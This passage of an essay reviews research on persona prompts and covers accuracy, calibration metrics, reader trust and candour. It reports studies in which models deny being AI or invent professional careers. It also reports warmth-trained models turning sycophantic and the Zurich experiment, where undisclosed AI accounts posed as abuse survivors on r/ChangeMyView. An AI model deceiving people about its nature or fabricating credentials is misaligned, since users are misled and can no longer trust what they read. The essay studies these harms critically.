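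Descriptions that suited the question sometimes improved accuracy. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, a suitable description raised Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy from 40.2% to 47.6%, while a randomly chosen one lowered it to 18.1%. Newer models varied less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 45.1% with no description, 47.8% with a suitable one and 41.8% with a random one. In all these runs, the system prompt told the model to be objective. The effects were generally larger without that instruction.

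The researchers examined 2,000 cases in which a random description of the asker changed whether the answer was right. In 868, the model's response included a claim not to know something. For example, without a description of the asker, the model answered "the Danube" when asked which river flows through the Iron Gate gorge. When the asker was described as an orthodontist, it replied that its own knowledge was "focused on dentistry", confusing the asker's identity with its own. This confusion was rare (35 cases). More often, the model withheld an answer because of an inference about the asker's intentions (229 cases) or refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the asker (206).

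A user who wants answers like those on r/AskHistorians might mention being a regular there, hoping for a more serious reply. That could improve answers to history questions but worsen answers to unrelated ones. Telling the model about the user's membership is different from asking the model to answer as a member, and we can infer little about the effects of one from a test of the other.

### From experts to subreddit members

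A subreddit prompt is usually much longer than the personas in these studies. On MMLU, the first five tokens of persona lowered accuracy by 3.6 points and the next 145 or so by only another 1.7, so it would be wrong to assume that accuracy keeps falling at a steady rate over a page of rules. Rules also describe the answer rather than the speaker, and may help where a list of fictional degrees doesn't. Basil and colleagues recommend task-specific instructions over personas for this reason. The finding by Ji and colleagues is more worrying, because if a role makes models worse at following instructions, they may also follow the accompanying rules less well. Ji and colleagues tested mechanical constraints, though, and a rule such as "answers must be in-depth" is more open to interpretation.

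Telling a model that it is a member of a community is also vaguer than telling it that it is an expert. *Understanding Health-Related Discussions on Reddit* describes r/AskDocs as a forum of about 270,000 members where verified health professionals answer alongside the public. Users with a "Physician" tag have sent their credentials to the moderators, according to *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, a study that used their replies. "A member of r/AskDocs" could therefore be a physician or a patient. A model that answers as a patient may lose accuracy, as several did when Basil and colleagues told them they were laypeople. Asking for a verified or tagged member avoids this but turns the prompt into an expert persona, and expert personas haven't reliably raised accuracy.

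Finally, most of the accuracy figures come from multiple-choice tests, where the model picks from a list that includes the right answer. On an exam question about whether Roman soldiers were paid in salt, the three sample answers at the start would all score the same, including the joke. A forum answer makes many claims, and each can be wrong. Suppose a model gets each claim right 95% of the time, independently of the others. An answer with five claims is entirely correct 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and one with twenty claims only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A persona that makes answers longer and more detailed could therefore increase the number of false statements a reader sees without changing the model's exam score.

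## Stated confidence and confident error

A persona that leaves a model's accuracy unchanged can still change the confidence expressed in its answers. Readers who can't check an answer have to judge it partly by how confident it sounds, so a persona that raises confidence without raising accuracy makes the model's wrong answers more likely to mislead.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and accuracy, and the usual measure of how far a model falls short of it is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of ten percentage points each. They then find the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average these differences, giving fuller bins more weight:

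ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions once as a layperson and once as an expert, and gets 60 right each time. It states 55% confidence in every answer as a layperson and 85% as an expert.

| | Layperson | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Stated confidence | 55% | 85% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | −5 points | +25 points |
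| ECE | 5 points | 25 points |
| Brier score | 0.2425 | 0.3025 |

The layperson is slightly underconfident and the expert is badly overconfident. ECE measures the size of the error but not its direction, so readers also need the signed gap.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence *f* (as a fraction) and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

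Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*f* − *o*)²

Lower is better. For the two personas, this gives:

- layperson: 0.6 × (0.55 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.55 − 0)² = 0.2425
- expert: 0.6 × (0.85 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.85 − 0)² = 0.3025

A model that said 50% every time would score 0.25, so a reader would be better off with that than with the expert's percentages.

A well-calibrated model's confidence can still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that got 60 of 100 answers right and stated 60% confidence in each would have an expected calibration error of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone find the 40 wrong answers. Many studies therefore also report the chance that a model gives a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing.

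### Confidence without a persona

Models tend to be overconfident even without an assigned role. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy depended heavily on difficulty. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%, but nearly all were underconfident on easy science questions. When asked to guess a person's age at death to within a year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right.

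If an expert persona added some confidence to every answer, it might improve calibration on easy questions but worsen it on hard ones. People probably bring their harder questions to a specialist forum's persona, and extra confidence would do the most damage on those.

Assistant training seems to cause much of the overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on the MMLU exam. On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points but also raised expected calibration error by 13.1 points. The post-trained models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, by an average of 18 points when asked for a percentage. Stated confidence can therefore depend on who is supposed to be speaking.

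### Experts and laypeople

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of expert and layperson personas. It tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, from high school to PhD level. The models answered as an expert in the subject, a layman and a randomly chosen person.

To measure accuracy, they told the model that it had the role and asked it to answer ten questions. To measure confidence, they used a separate prompt about somebody else. It described a person called A, who had the role, and asked how many of the ten questions A would answer correctly. They then compared the model's error about A with its error about itself:

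overplacement = (confidence in A − accuracy in role) − (confidence in self − own accuracy)

In all three models, stated confidence was higher than accuracy for experts and lower for laypeople. Llama and GPT-4o were also underconfident as the randomly chosen person, while Claude was about right. Accuracy stayed similar across the roles, so the differences came almost entirely from the confidence estimates. The paper shows the size of these differences only in charts.

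The result is weaker evidence about personas than it first appears, because the test doesn't directly show that a model playing an expert becomes surer of its own answers. Real experts answer more physics questions correctly than laypeople, so it is reasonable to predict a high score for an expert called A. The prediction counts as an error only because the researchers compared it with the model's own score in the role, and calling a model a layman in the prompt doesn't remove its knowledge of physics.

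Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to a community persona. It assigned the model itself a race, gender and age group and asked it to "estimate how many questions you can answer correctly". Llama and Claude were underconfident in all of these roles, while GPT-4o's estimates stayed fairly balanced. Accuracy again changed little. A role can therefore shift the stated confidence of at least some models. The findings about particular groups are less reliable, since the paper describes Asian personas as the most confident in one place and as a cause of underconfidence in another.

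### Newer tests of roles and confidence

All three models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the expert and layperson test on current ones. The nearest study from 2026, *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues), tested personalities instead. It had five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, judge how relevant documents were to a search query and state their confidence. Models given a highly conscientious personality were suitably confident when right but too confident when wrong. An unconscientious personality gave the best balance. A diligent persona may therefore not be a suitably doubtful one, although judging relevance is quite different from answering questions.

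Jeon and Lee (2025), in *A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities*, asked two versions of Google's Gemma model to act as an auditor checking clinical trial reports. They conclude that this role worsened calibration. But compared with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, the role lowered one model's average confidence from 81% to 75% and barely changed the other's (91% against 90%). They also compared confidence with a strict measure of sentence overlap, on which both models scored below 0.1, so almost any stated confidence would have looked excessive.

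Stated confidence can also shift for reasons unrelated to expertise. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three small open models with short critical, approving or irrelevant remarks placed before the question. The remarks consistently raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its link to the probabilities the models assigned internally. Asking the models to match their stated confidence to those probabilities had no significant effect. A page of subreddit rules might likewise change the confidence percentages a model gives, whatever the rules are about, and adding a rule that asks for honest percentages might not correct them.

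Asking a model to answer as a layperson may also change the confidence percentages it states more than the way it writes. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that models asked to reason as novices still wrote smooth, coherent solutions with little of a learner's hesitation. A model in a layperson's role could state 55% confidence in an answer and still write it in the assured style of a textbook.

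### Asking for confidence separately

Xu and colleagues propose a remedy called answer-free confidence estimation. They give the model ten questions and have it estimate how many it could answer correctly, and they request the answers in a separate prompt. They suspect that producing an answer interferes with judging how hard the question is, but they haven't established why the method works.

The table gives each model's average ECE in percentage points over nine combinations of subject and level, without any persona.

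| Model | Confidence given with each answer | Estimated score given with ten answers | Estimated score, no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

The last two columns are the fairest comparison because the model gives a score out of ten in both. These averages come from the paper's results for each subject, since its summary column appears to swap Claude and GPT-4o. The paper reports a 58.4% reduction for GPT-4o from the first method to the last, but that figure fits Claude, and GPT-4o's reduction was about 43%.

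Calibration improved most on hard questions. On PhD-level chemistry, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 48.5 to 16.1 points. On high-school biology, where the models were right about 90% of the time or more, the remedy raised ECE for all three, and Claude's rose from 2.3 to 11.3 points. The researchers warn that the remedy can cause underconfidence on easy questions.

The new method also helped with open-ended factual questions. On 100 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o's average confidence fell from 87% with the ordinary method to 25% with the new one, while its accuracy rose from 31% to 36%. The paper reports an ECE of 6 points for the new method. That can't be right, because ECE is never smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, which here is 11 points. The ordinary method's ECE was 56 points, far above either figure.

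Newer models may not benefit from estimating their confidence before they answer. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after answering questions on facts, logic and mathematics. The later estimate had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) in five of the six comparisons, though some differences were small. GPT-5.4's ECE on logic fell from 38 to 29 points, and Claude's on mathematics fell from 19 to 11. Claude's confidence before answering the mathematics questions was no better than chance at separating those it would get right from those it would get wrong. Its confidence afterwards was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 79% of the time.

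Kale's study isn't a direct repeat of the older one, because it measured confidence one question at a time and used a separate prompt for the later estimate. The older study's ordinary method used a single prompt for both the answer and the confidence. Both studies are compatible with the idea that a separate prompt helps, but the newer results suggest that the model should attempt the question first.

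Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the model's answer in the user's message, as if the user had written it, and then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Expected calibration error was 10 to 26 points lower on average than when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked for confidence. Someone using a community persona could paste the persona's answer into a new conversation, with no role assigned, and ask how likely it is to be right. Nobody has tested this with personas, and the study covered only six open models of modest size.

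### More caveats and more authority

Most answers don't include a confidence percentage, so readers judge confidence from the writing. The retrieval and metric analysis by Xiao and colleagues found that expert roles made answers deeper but less clear, with almost no change in accuracy. When the prompt included a detailed role chosen to fit the question, answers were substantially longer and often had more caveats, specialist terms and structured recommendations.

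The average safety score rose from 4.69 to 4.81 out of 5 with these roles. A bare title such as "You are an expert economist" lowered it slightly, to 4.63. The extra caution probably came from the detailed role descriptions rather than the claim of expertise. The researchers had written those descriptions to encourage professional terminology, so some of the jargon came directly from the instructions. The AI judge may also have favoured longer answers.

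An answer can contain more hedges and still seem more authoritative, because careful qualification is part of how experts write. It also matters what the hedges apply to. Two constructed answers to the question about Roman pay show the difference. A casual answer might be:

> Roman soldiers were probably paid partly in salt.

An expert-sounding one might be:

> Practice varied between provinces, and the evidence for the early Republic is fragmentary. Even so, legionaries received part of their *stipendium* in salt, which their commanders issued alongside grain.

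Both answers are wrong. The casual one hedges the false claim, while the longer, expert-sounding one states it flatly and adds two caveats about other matters. Counting hedges would make the expert-sounding answer seem more cautious, but most readers would probably find it more convincing.

The detail about grain also makes the longer answer sound better informed. Ji and colleagues use the term "authoritative specificity" for the concrete, sometimes unsupported details that make a persona's answer sound expert. These details can persist through a conversation. In all four Qwen models they tested, the score for avoiding unsupported details fell by 7 to 8 points between the first and second turns and didn't recover. Each score covered the whole conversation up to that point, so some of the fall reflects the added text. Still, a user who asks a follow-up question may get an answer that builds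 on an earlier unsupported detail.

### How readers respond

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) reports experiments in which people overestimated how often a model's answers were right when they saw its default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. When the explanations instead reflected the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

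Confident wording can also lead people to rely on wrong answers. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people relied on about 65% of answers that contained expressions of certainty. The researchers estimated how often someone would rely on a confident error by multiplying reliance rates like this one by the share of a model's answers that were wrong but confidently worded. The estimates were nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B.

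The invented expert persona got 40 of 100 questions wrong. By the same calculation, if all 40 wrong answers sounded certain and readers relied on 65% of them, readers would accept 26. The layperson's errors would probably mislead fewer people. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research in which hedged wording lowered trust and confident wording raised it, even for wrong answers. But hedging every answer equally would also lower trust in the 60 right ones.

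Readers also take cues from features other than wording. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists citations and structured responses, along with an assertive tone, as forms of "expert mimicry" that can make a model seem more certain and authoritative. People make similar mistakes about each other. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes research in which people relied on witnesses' signs of confidence even when the testimony contained contradictions.

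People can notice that an AI adviser is unreliable and still find it persuasive. In one experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants talked to human and AI advisers and then rated them. Some advisers were in a consistently helpful condition, and others were in a mixed condition where advice could be misleading.

| Average rating | Human, helpful | AI, mixed | AI, helpful |
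|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | 4.5 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Reliable | 4.3 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| Deceptive | 3.5 | 4.8 | 3.5 |

Participants rated the AI advisers in the mixed condition as more deceptive and slightly less reliable than the helpful humans, but also more persuasive. These ratings are impressions from a survey and don't measure how often people followed the advice.

### From expert style to a forum's style

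No study has measured stated confidence or readers' trust under a subreddit persona, so any conclusion about communities must be inferred from this work on experts and wording. A forum such as r/AskHistorians rewards long, assured, sourced answers. Moderation and checking make those features some evidence of accuracy on the forum, but a model can copy the features without being moderated or checked in the same way.

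The persona could therefore make answers seem more reliable without much effect on accuracy, since most tests of expert personas on commercial models found accuracy roughly unchanged. The effect might be stronger for readers who know the forum and trust the imitation because of the forum's reputation.

A persona from a casual forum could have the opposite effect. The joke about legionaries holding out their helmets on payday was correct, but a reader would probably trust it less than the long answer about salt issued with grain.

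## Candour: sincerity, frankness and disclosure

A persona can make an answer less candid by adding an invented biography, such as the fifteen years of teaching in the earlier example about Roman pay. It can also affect candour less visibly, by changing how likely the model is to tell users that they are wrong.

### Lying, error and performance

People lie when they sincerely assert something they believe is false, and are mistaken when they believe a false claim. An actor playing Hamlet who claims to be a prince is neither lying nor mistaken, because the audience knows it is watching a play. Performed statements like this rely on a shared understanding, and the same words can deceive someone who doesn't share it.

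A user who asks for an r/AskHistorians persona knows that its claim to have taught for fifteen years is fictional. But the user has agreed only to a fictional speaker and presumably still wants true history. If the persona falsely adds that Rome paid its soldiers in salt, it misleads the user as much as the same claim would without a persona.

Some of a persona's invented experiences also serve as evidence for its answer. Suppose the persona writes, "I've read hundreds of army pay records and none of them mentions salt." This is harmless as a fictional character's biography, but it also gives the user a made-up reason to believe the answer. The same problem arises with Gwern's simulated commenter, who had "tried x over 100×". Knowing that the speaker is fictional protects users only if they also remember to discount everything the speaker claims to have seen or done.

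A reader who finds the answer pasted into a discussion has not agreed to role-play, and will take the false claim of fifteen years of teaching as a real credential. The model wrote the same words whether or not the reader knows about the prompt, so most of the blame falls on the person who pasted the answer without mentioning it.

A harder case is a user who put the persona in their standing instructions weeks ago and has forgotten about it. They asked for the role, but they now read the answer much as the stranger does. The model usually cannot detect this, since a new question about Rome looks the same whether or not the user remembers the persona. It can still answer truthfully if the user asks who is speaking.

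### What a model represents as true while in a role

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked inside models for evidence of whether false statements made in a role are performances or mistakes. They used 15 historical personas, ten of them real people such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types such as a Victorian spiritualist. They mainly tested Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the key tests on the much smaller Qwen 3 8B.

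For each persona, the researchers wrote 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed and 120 that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through a luminiferous aether, but not that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both claims are false, so any difference in how the model treats them should come from the persona.

The researchers then used a truth probe, a simple classifier that scores how strongly a model's internal activity resembles its activity for true statements. They trained the probe on 800 true and 800 false statements unrelated to the personas.

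With only a system prompt, Llama identified as the persona in every answer to questions about its name, birthplace and era. The prompt had a much smaller effect on the probe scores. For all 15 personas, the persona's false beliefs scored somewhat higher relative to the other falsehoods than before, but they stayed close to those falsehoods and didn't move into the range of true statements. On Qwen, the effect of a prompt appeared in only nine of the 15 personas.

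Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether models would stand by these beliefs. They presented a false claim as the model's own answer and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The table gives results for three kinds of further training on Llama. The last row covers emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material (here, bad medical advice) makes a model behave badly in general. The probe column shows how far false claims moved on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one.

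| Training | Movement towards "true" | False claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training, a more intensive method | +0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% |

The misaligned model faced different claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the others. Prompted personas defended their false beliefs even less often than those trained on 300 answers.

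When challenged, models often withdrew a claim without leaving the role. A model playing Darwin, trained on in-character answers, asserted that the aether carries light. When challenged, it replied "I confess I am no physicist" and withdrew the claim. One would expect roughly this from a performer who knows the real answer.

However, some of the backing down was probably agreeableness, since the same trained personas defended their true statements only 65% of the time. A persona's reply to "Are you sure?" is therefore some evidence of whether its original claim was true, but a retraction doesn't prove that the claim was false.

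The researchers warn that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. The training statements were plain facts, while the persona's beliefs were plausible falsehoods. The researchers also trained the probe on plain text but used it on text formatted as a chat. On Llama, it still worked on chat text in a late layer of the network but did no better than chance in some middle layers. The main results for prompts come from the late layer, but several supporting analyses use a middle layer where the probe did no better than chance.

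No one has run these tests on a community persona. If the result carries over, a model that repeats a myth popular on a forum because it was prompted to play a member is usually playing the role rather than mistaken, though the user reads the same false claim either way. This would fit the presentation account better than the selection account, at least for assistants.

### How firmly a persona holds

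A persona can change how a model talks about itself without changing what it is willing to do. Berczi, Kim and colleagues built a test called Personascope (2026) to measure the two separately. Persona-adoption depth is how consistently the model speaks as the character, including under pressure to stop. Value drift is how much adopting the character changes the model's answers to prompts with moral stakes. A judge model scored 30 items for each combination of model, persona and method.

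Researchers created four versions of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. All four introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version based on example conversations refused, while the one based on a system prompt recommended turning the public against them. The Marie Curie persona, by contrast, reached deep adoption with almost no drift. No persona showed high drift without deep adoption.

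On GPT-4.1, a two-sentence system prompt produced a persona at least as deep as fine-tuning did, but the result depended heavily on the model. With a Voldemort system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96 out of 1 for depth, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.35, mainly because it kept speaking as an assistant. Most combinations had only eight samples per item. Wording also mattered a great deal, and one measure of in-character excuses fell from 0.94 to 0.55 when the researchers replaced leading questions with open ones.

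A well-behaved forum regular would presumably resemble Curie, with deep adoption and little value drift. But value drift here measures almost entirely movement towards harm, so a persona that made a model guess more often or invent a career would barely raise the drift score.

The depth score is more relevant to candour. One of its items is a request for the model to step out of any character and say who it really is, and the model scores higher if it stays in character. A deep persona is therefore a problem for someone who has forgotten the prompt, even if the persona's values are faultless.

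### Frankness and tone

Communities also have rules about tone, which could affect whether a model tells a user something unwelcome. A support forum may ask members to be kind. On r/ChangeMyView, people post opinions and invite others to change them, and every direct reply must challenge some part of the post.

The best evidence on kindness comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their content, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, including GPT-4o itself and two versions of Llama. They tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, sometimes adding to the question a remark about the user's feelings or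 a false belief ("I think the answer is London").

Warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four sets of questions. The table shows the increase in error rate. The figures come from separate statistical analyses, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors in warm models |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 points |
| Question and admiration for the model | 5.2 points |
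| Question and sadness | 11.9 points |
| Question and a false belief | 11.0 points |
| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The warm models were least reliable when users were sad or mistaken and most needed a correction. Yet they scored about as well as the original models on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Most persona studies use exams like these, so they could easily miss this loss of reliability.

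The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better, so fine-tuning alone did not make the warm models worse. The researchers acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth, but bluntness did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it.

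Most of this concerns training, which changes the model itself. The study also gave three of the models the warmth instructions as a system prompt, which is closer to pasting in a forum's tone rules. The effect was smaller and less consistent than with training, but when the user stated a false belief, performance still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test a cold system prompt, so the study doesn't show whether telling a model to be blunt makes it franker.

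These models kept their identity as assistants and didn't play community members, so applying the results to communities is an inference. A support forum persona would probably be more inclined to agree with a user's mistake, especially if the user sounded upset. A strict history forum is closer to the cold style, so its persona might correct people more readily.

Frankness means saying what one takes to be true, so forced disagreement can be as uncandid as flattery. If a user correctly posts to a simulated r/ChangeMyView that Roman soldiers were not paid in salt, a model required to disagree must still find something to challenge. It might question a detail or defend the myth. Forced disagreement may still be useful to a user who wants criticism of a draft, provided they remember that the rule would have produced an objection to any draft.

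### Invented careers

When given a professional persona, models often describe how they learned the profession. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) gave 16 open models four such personas and asked each model how it had acquired its knowledge, then asked three questions about its reasoning, its limits and why anyone should trust it. Diep never asked directly whether the speaker was an AI, and counted a response as disclosure if the model acknowledged being one in any way, even while staying in character.

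Without a professional persona, models disclosed that they were AI in at least 99.8% of responses. With one, the average was 36.2%.

| Persona | Responses that disclosed |
|---|---|
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

On the opening question, the model disclosed that it was an AI in 3.8% of its responses as the neurosurgeon. In one conversation it described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years. It was elaborating on its prompt, which had supplied the 25 years and a career at leading hospitals. The financial adviser's prompt mentioned only hundreds of clients. Each persona was tested with one wording, so the difference in disclosure between them may come from these biographies as much as from the professions.

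Some models disclosed in about three-quarters of their responses as professionals and others hardly ever. Larger models were not reliably better.

A further experiment changed the wording of the neurosurgeon prompt and left the rest alone:

| Change to the prompt | Responses that disclosed |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| "You are roleplaying as" instead of "You are" | 12.4% |
| Added "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
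| Added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |

The specific instruction worked far better than the general one, presumably because a model can follow the general one by answering as an honest neurosurgeon. The specific instruction raised disclosure by more than ten points in 12 of the 16 models, but lowered it by 8 points in one. Calling the persona role-play lowered disclosure. The term reminds the prompt's writer that the speaker is fictional, but it seems to have made the model stay in character, which can mislead anyone who hasn't seen the prompt.

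A community persona needn't include a biography, and "a member of r/AskHistorians" gives less detail about a person than "a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience". A prompt that asks for a flaired member with a doctorate is much closer to the one Diep tested. Adding the sentence about one's true nature is easy and is the best-supported precaution so far, although the test covered only open models and one persona.

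### Denying being an AI

Asking a model directly whether it is human helps less than one might expect. In *Disclosure By Design*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked six models, in text, 20 versions of questions such as "Are you a human?" The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Kimi K2 Thinking. Each model answered under 35 system prompts, ten times each.

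As plain assistants, nearly all the models disclosed that they were AIs almost every time. With a simple persona prompt such as "You are female called Jane who is 20 years old", the disclosure rate fell below 50% for most of them. Telling the model never to break character lowered the rate further, and telling it not to say that it was an AI brought the rate below 1.5% for every model. Adding an instruction to disclose when asked to that last prompt raised the rate, but it stayed below 25%.

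Not every failure to disclose was a lie, because the researchers counted evasions such as "Nah, I don't really 'identify' as anything" along with outright claims to be human. They also asked only one question per conversation, in English, and the models are older than the best current ones. Lu and colleagues found that models given a professional role near their usual character, such as lawyer, tended to keep calling themselves an AI, so a model playing a scholarly forum member might disclose that it is an AI more readily than one playing Jane. But "member" strongly implies a human being, and no study has asked a model simulating a community member whether it is a real person.

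Gausen and colleagues propose that models should always tell the truth about being an AI when someone asks, but may otherwise stay in a role. They treat "Are you a maths tutor?" as a question about the role, so the model can say yes, and "Are you a human?" as a question about identity, so it must say no. This allows a model to say that it is a regular on r/AskHistorians while admitting that it is a program.

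The distinction is useful but doesn't settle how to treat invented experience. "Have you taught Roman history?" sounds like a question about the role, but someone deciding whether to trust the answer needs to know that the model has no teaching experience. A model could fully meet the standard and still claim fifteen years of classroom experience until somebody asked whether it was human.

### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

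Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit with almost four million members, to try to change people's minds. They did not tell anyone there that the comments came from an AI with a persona. Posters on the subreddit give a "delta" to any comment that changes their view, so the researchers could count how often they succeeded.

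The draft write-up of the experiment, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three conditions. In the generic condition, models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's past comments. For the community-aligned condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on earlier comments that had won deltas, so it would pick up the forum's style and unwritten norms. In every condition, a system generated 16 replies and a judge model chose the best one. A researcher checked each comment before it was posted.

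| Source of comments | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% |
| Generic | 17% |
| Community-aligned | 9% |
| Human members | 3% |

The team commented on 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 whose authors hadn't deleted them. The version trained to sound like the community was the least persuasive of the three, though still much more persuasive than the human members. Training on people's comments may have pulled the model towards their level of persuasiveness. But the generic and personalised replies came from three different models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the community-aligned version may instead have had weaker replies to choose from. It was also fine-tuned rather than prompted. A delta shows that a comment persuaded someone but doesn't measure whether the comment was true.

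According to the draft, no user raised a concern that the comments might come from an AI. The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them in March 2025, and told members the following month. Their statement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), lists some of the people the accounts had pretended to be, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In one comment, an account claimed to have survived statutory rape at 15 and gave the attacker's age and methods. The draft doesn't mention these identities.

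Members of r/ChangeMyView had every reason to read these comments as people's accounts of their own lives, although the same words could have been performance in a novel or a private role-play. The subreddit banned undisclosed AI content, and its moderators called it a "decidedly human space". The researchers admitted breaking the rule and apologised, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it.

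Outside researchers mostly criticised the experiment harshly. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose if they didn't. Losing that trust would harm even people who never read any of the comments.

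The dispute over responsibility began with the ethics approval. According to Swissinfo, a researcher submitted the proposal to a university ethics committee in April 2024 as one of four studies, and it was the only one that involved AI bots. The moderators say the team later switched from values-based arguments to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The university said the committee had warned the researchers that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes, but that its advice was "not legally binding", according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*.

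The committee's chair told the moderators that the lead researcher had received a formal warning and that future reviews would be stricter. The university at first rejected the moderators' request to stop publication, saying that the findings were important and the risks minimal. After the public reaction, the researchers decided "of their own accord" not to publish, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Reddit banned the accounts and called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" in a statement quoted by Ho (2025).

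### The companies' own rules

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for their models' behaviour, and both allow role-play. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, applies its honesty standards to sincere assertions. Playing a role that the user has set up doesn't count as lying, but Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely.

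The main difficulty is telling whether a user is asking sincerely. A user who types "Are you human?" in the middle of a story might be speaking as a character or might have lost track of what they are talking to. Gausen and colleagues avoid the problem by having the model disclose that it is an AI whenever anyone asks. That would sometimes spoil a scene for a user who was only playing, but this seems better than deceiving someone who really wanted to know.

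Under the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the default is that a model shouldn't mislead the user, either by stating falsehoods or by withholding something important, but explicit instructions can override this. That makes role-play simple to permit. The objection is that the person who gives the instruction may not be the person who reads the answer. A company can write the system prompt for a chatbot that its customers use, without those customers having agreed to the instruction. A narrower exception would let people waive honesty only in answers they receive themselves.

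Neither rule helps much when a reader sees only a pasted answer, because that reader can't ask the model anything. The person who pastes the answer has to say where it came from.

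## Giving the rules without the role

A prompt can ask for the standards of r/AskHistorians without asking the model to pretend to be a member. The model then doesn't need to invent a career, and readers are less likely to mistake it for a person. The answers would get worse only if pretending to be a member was itself improving them.

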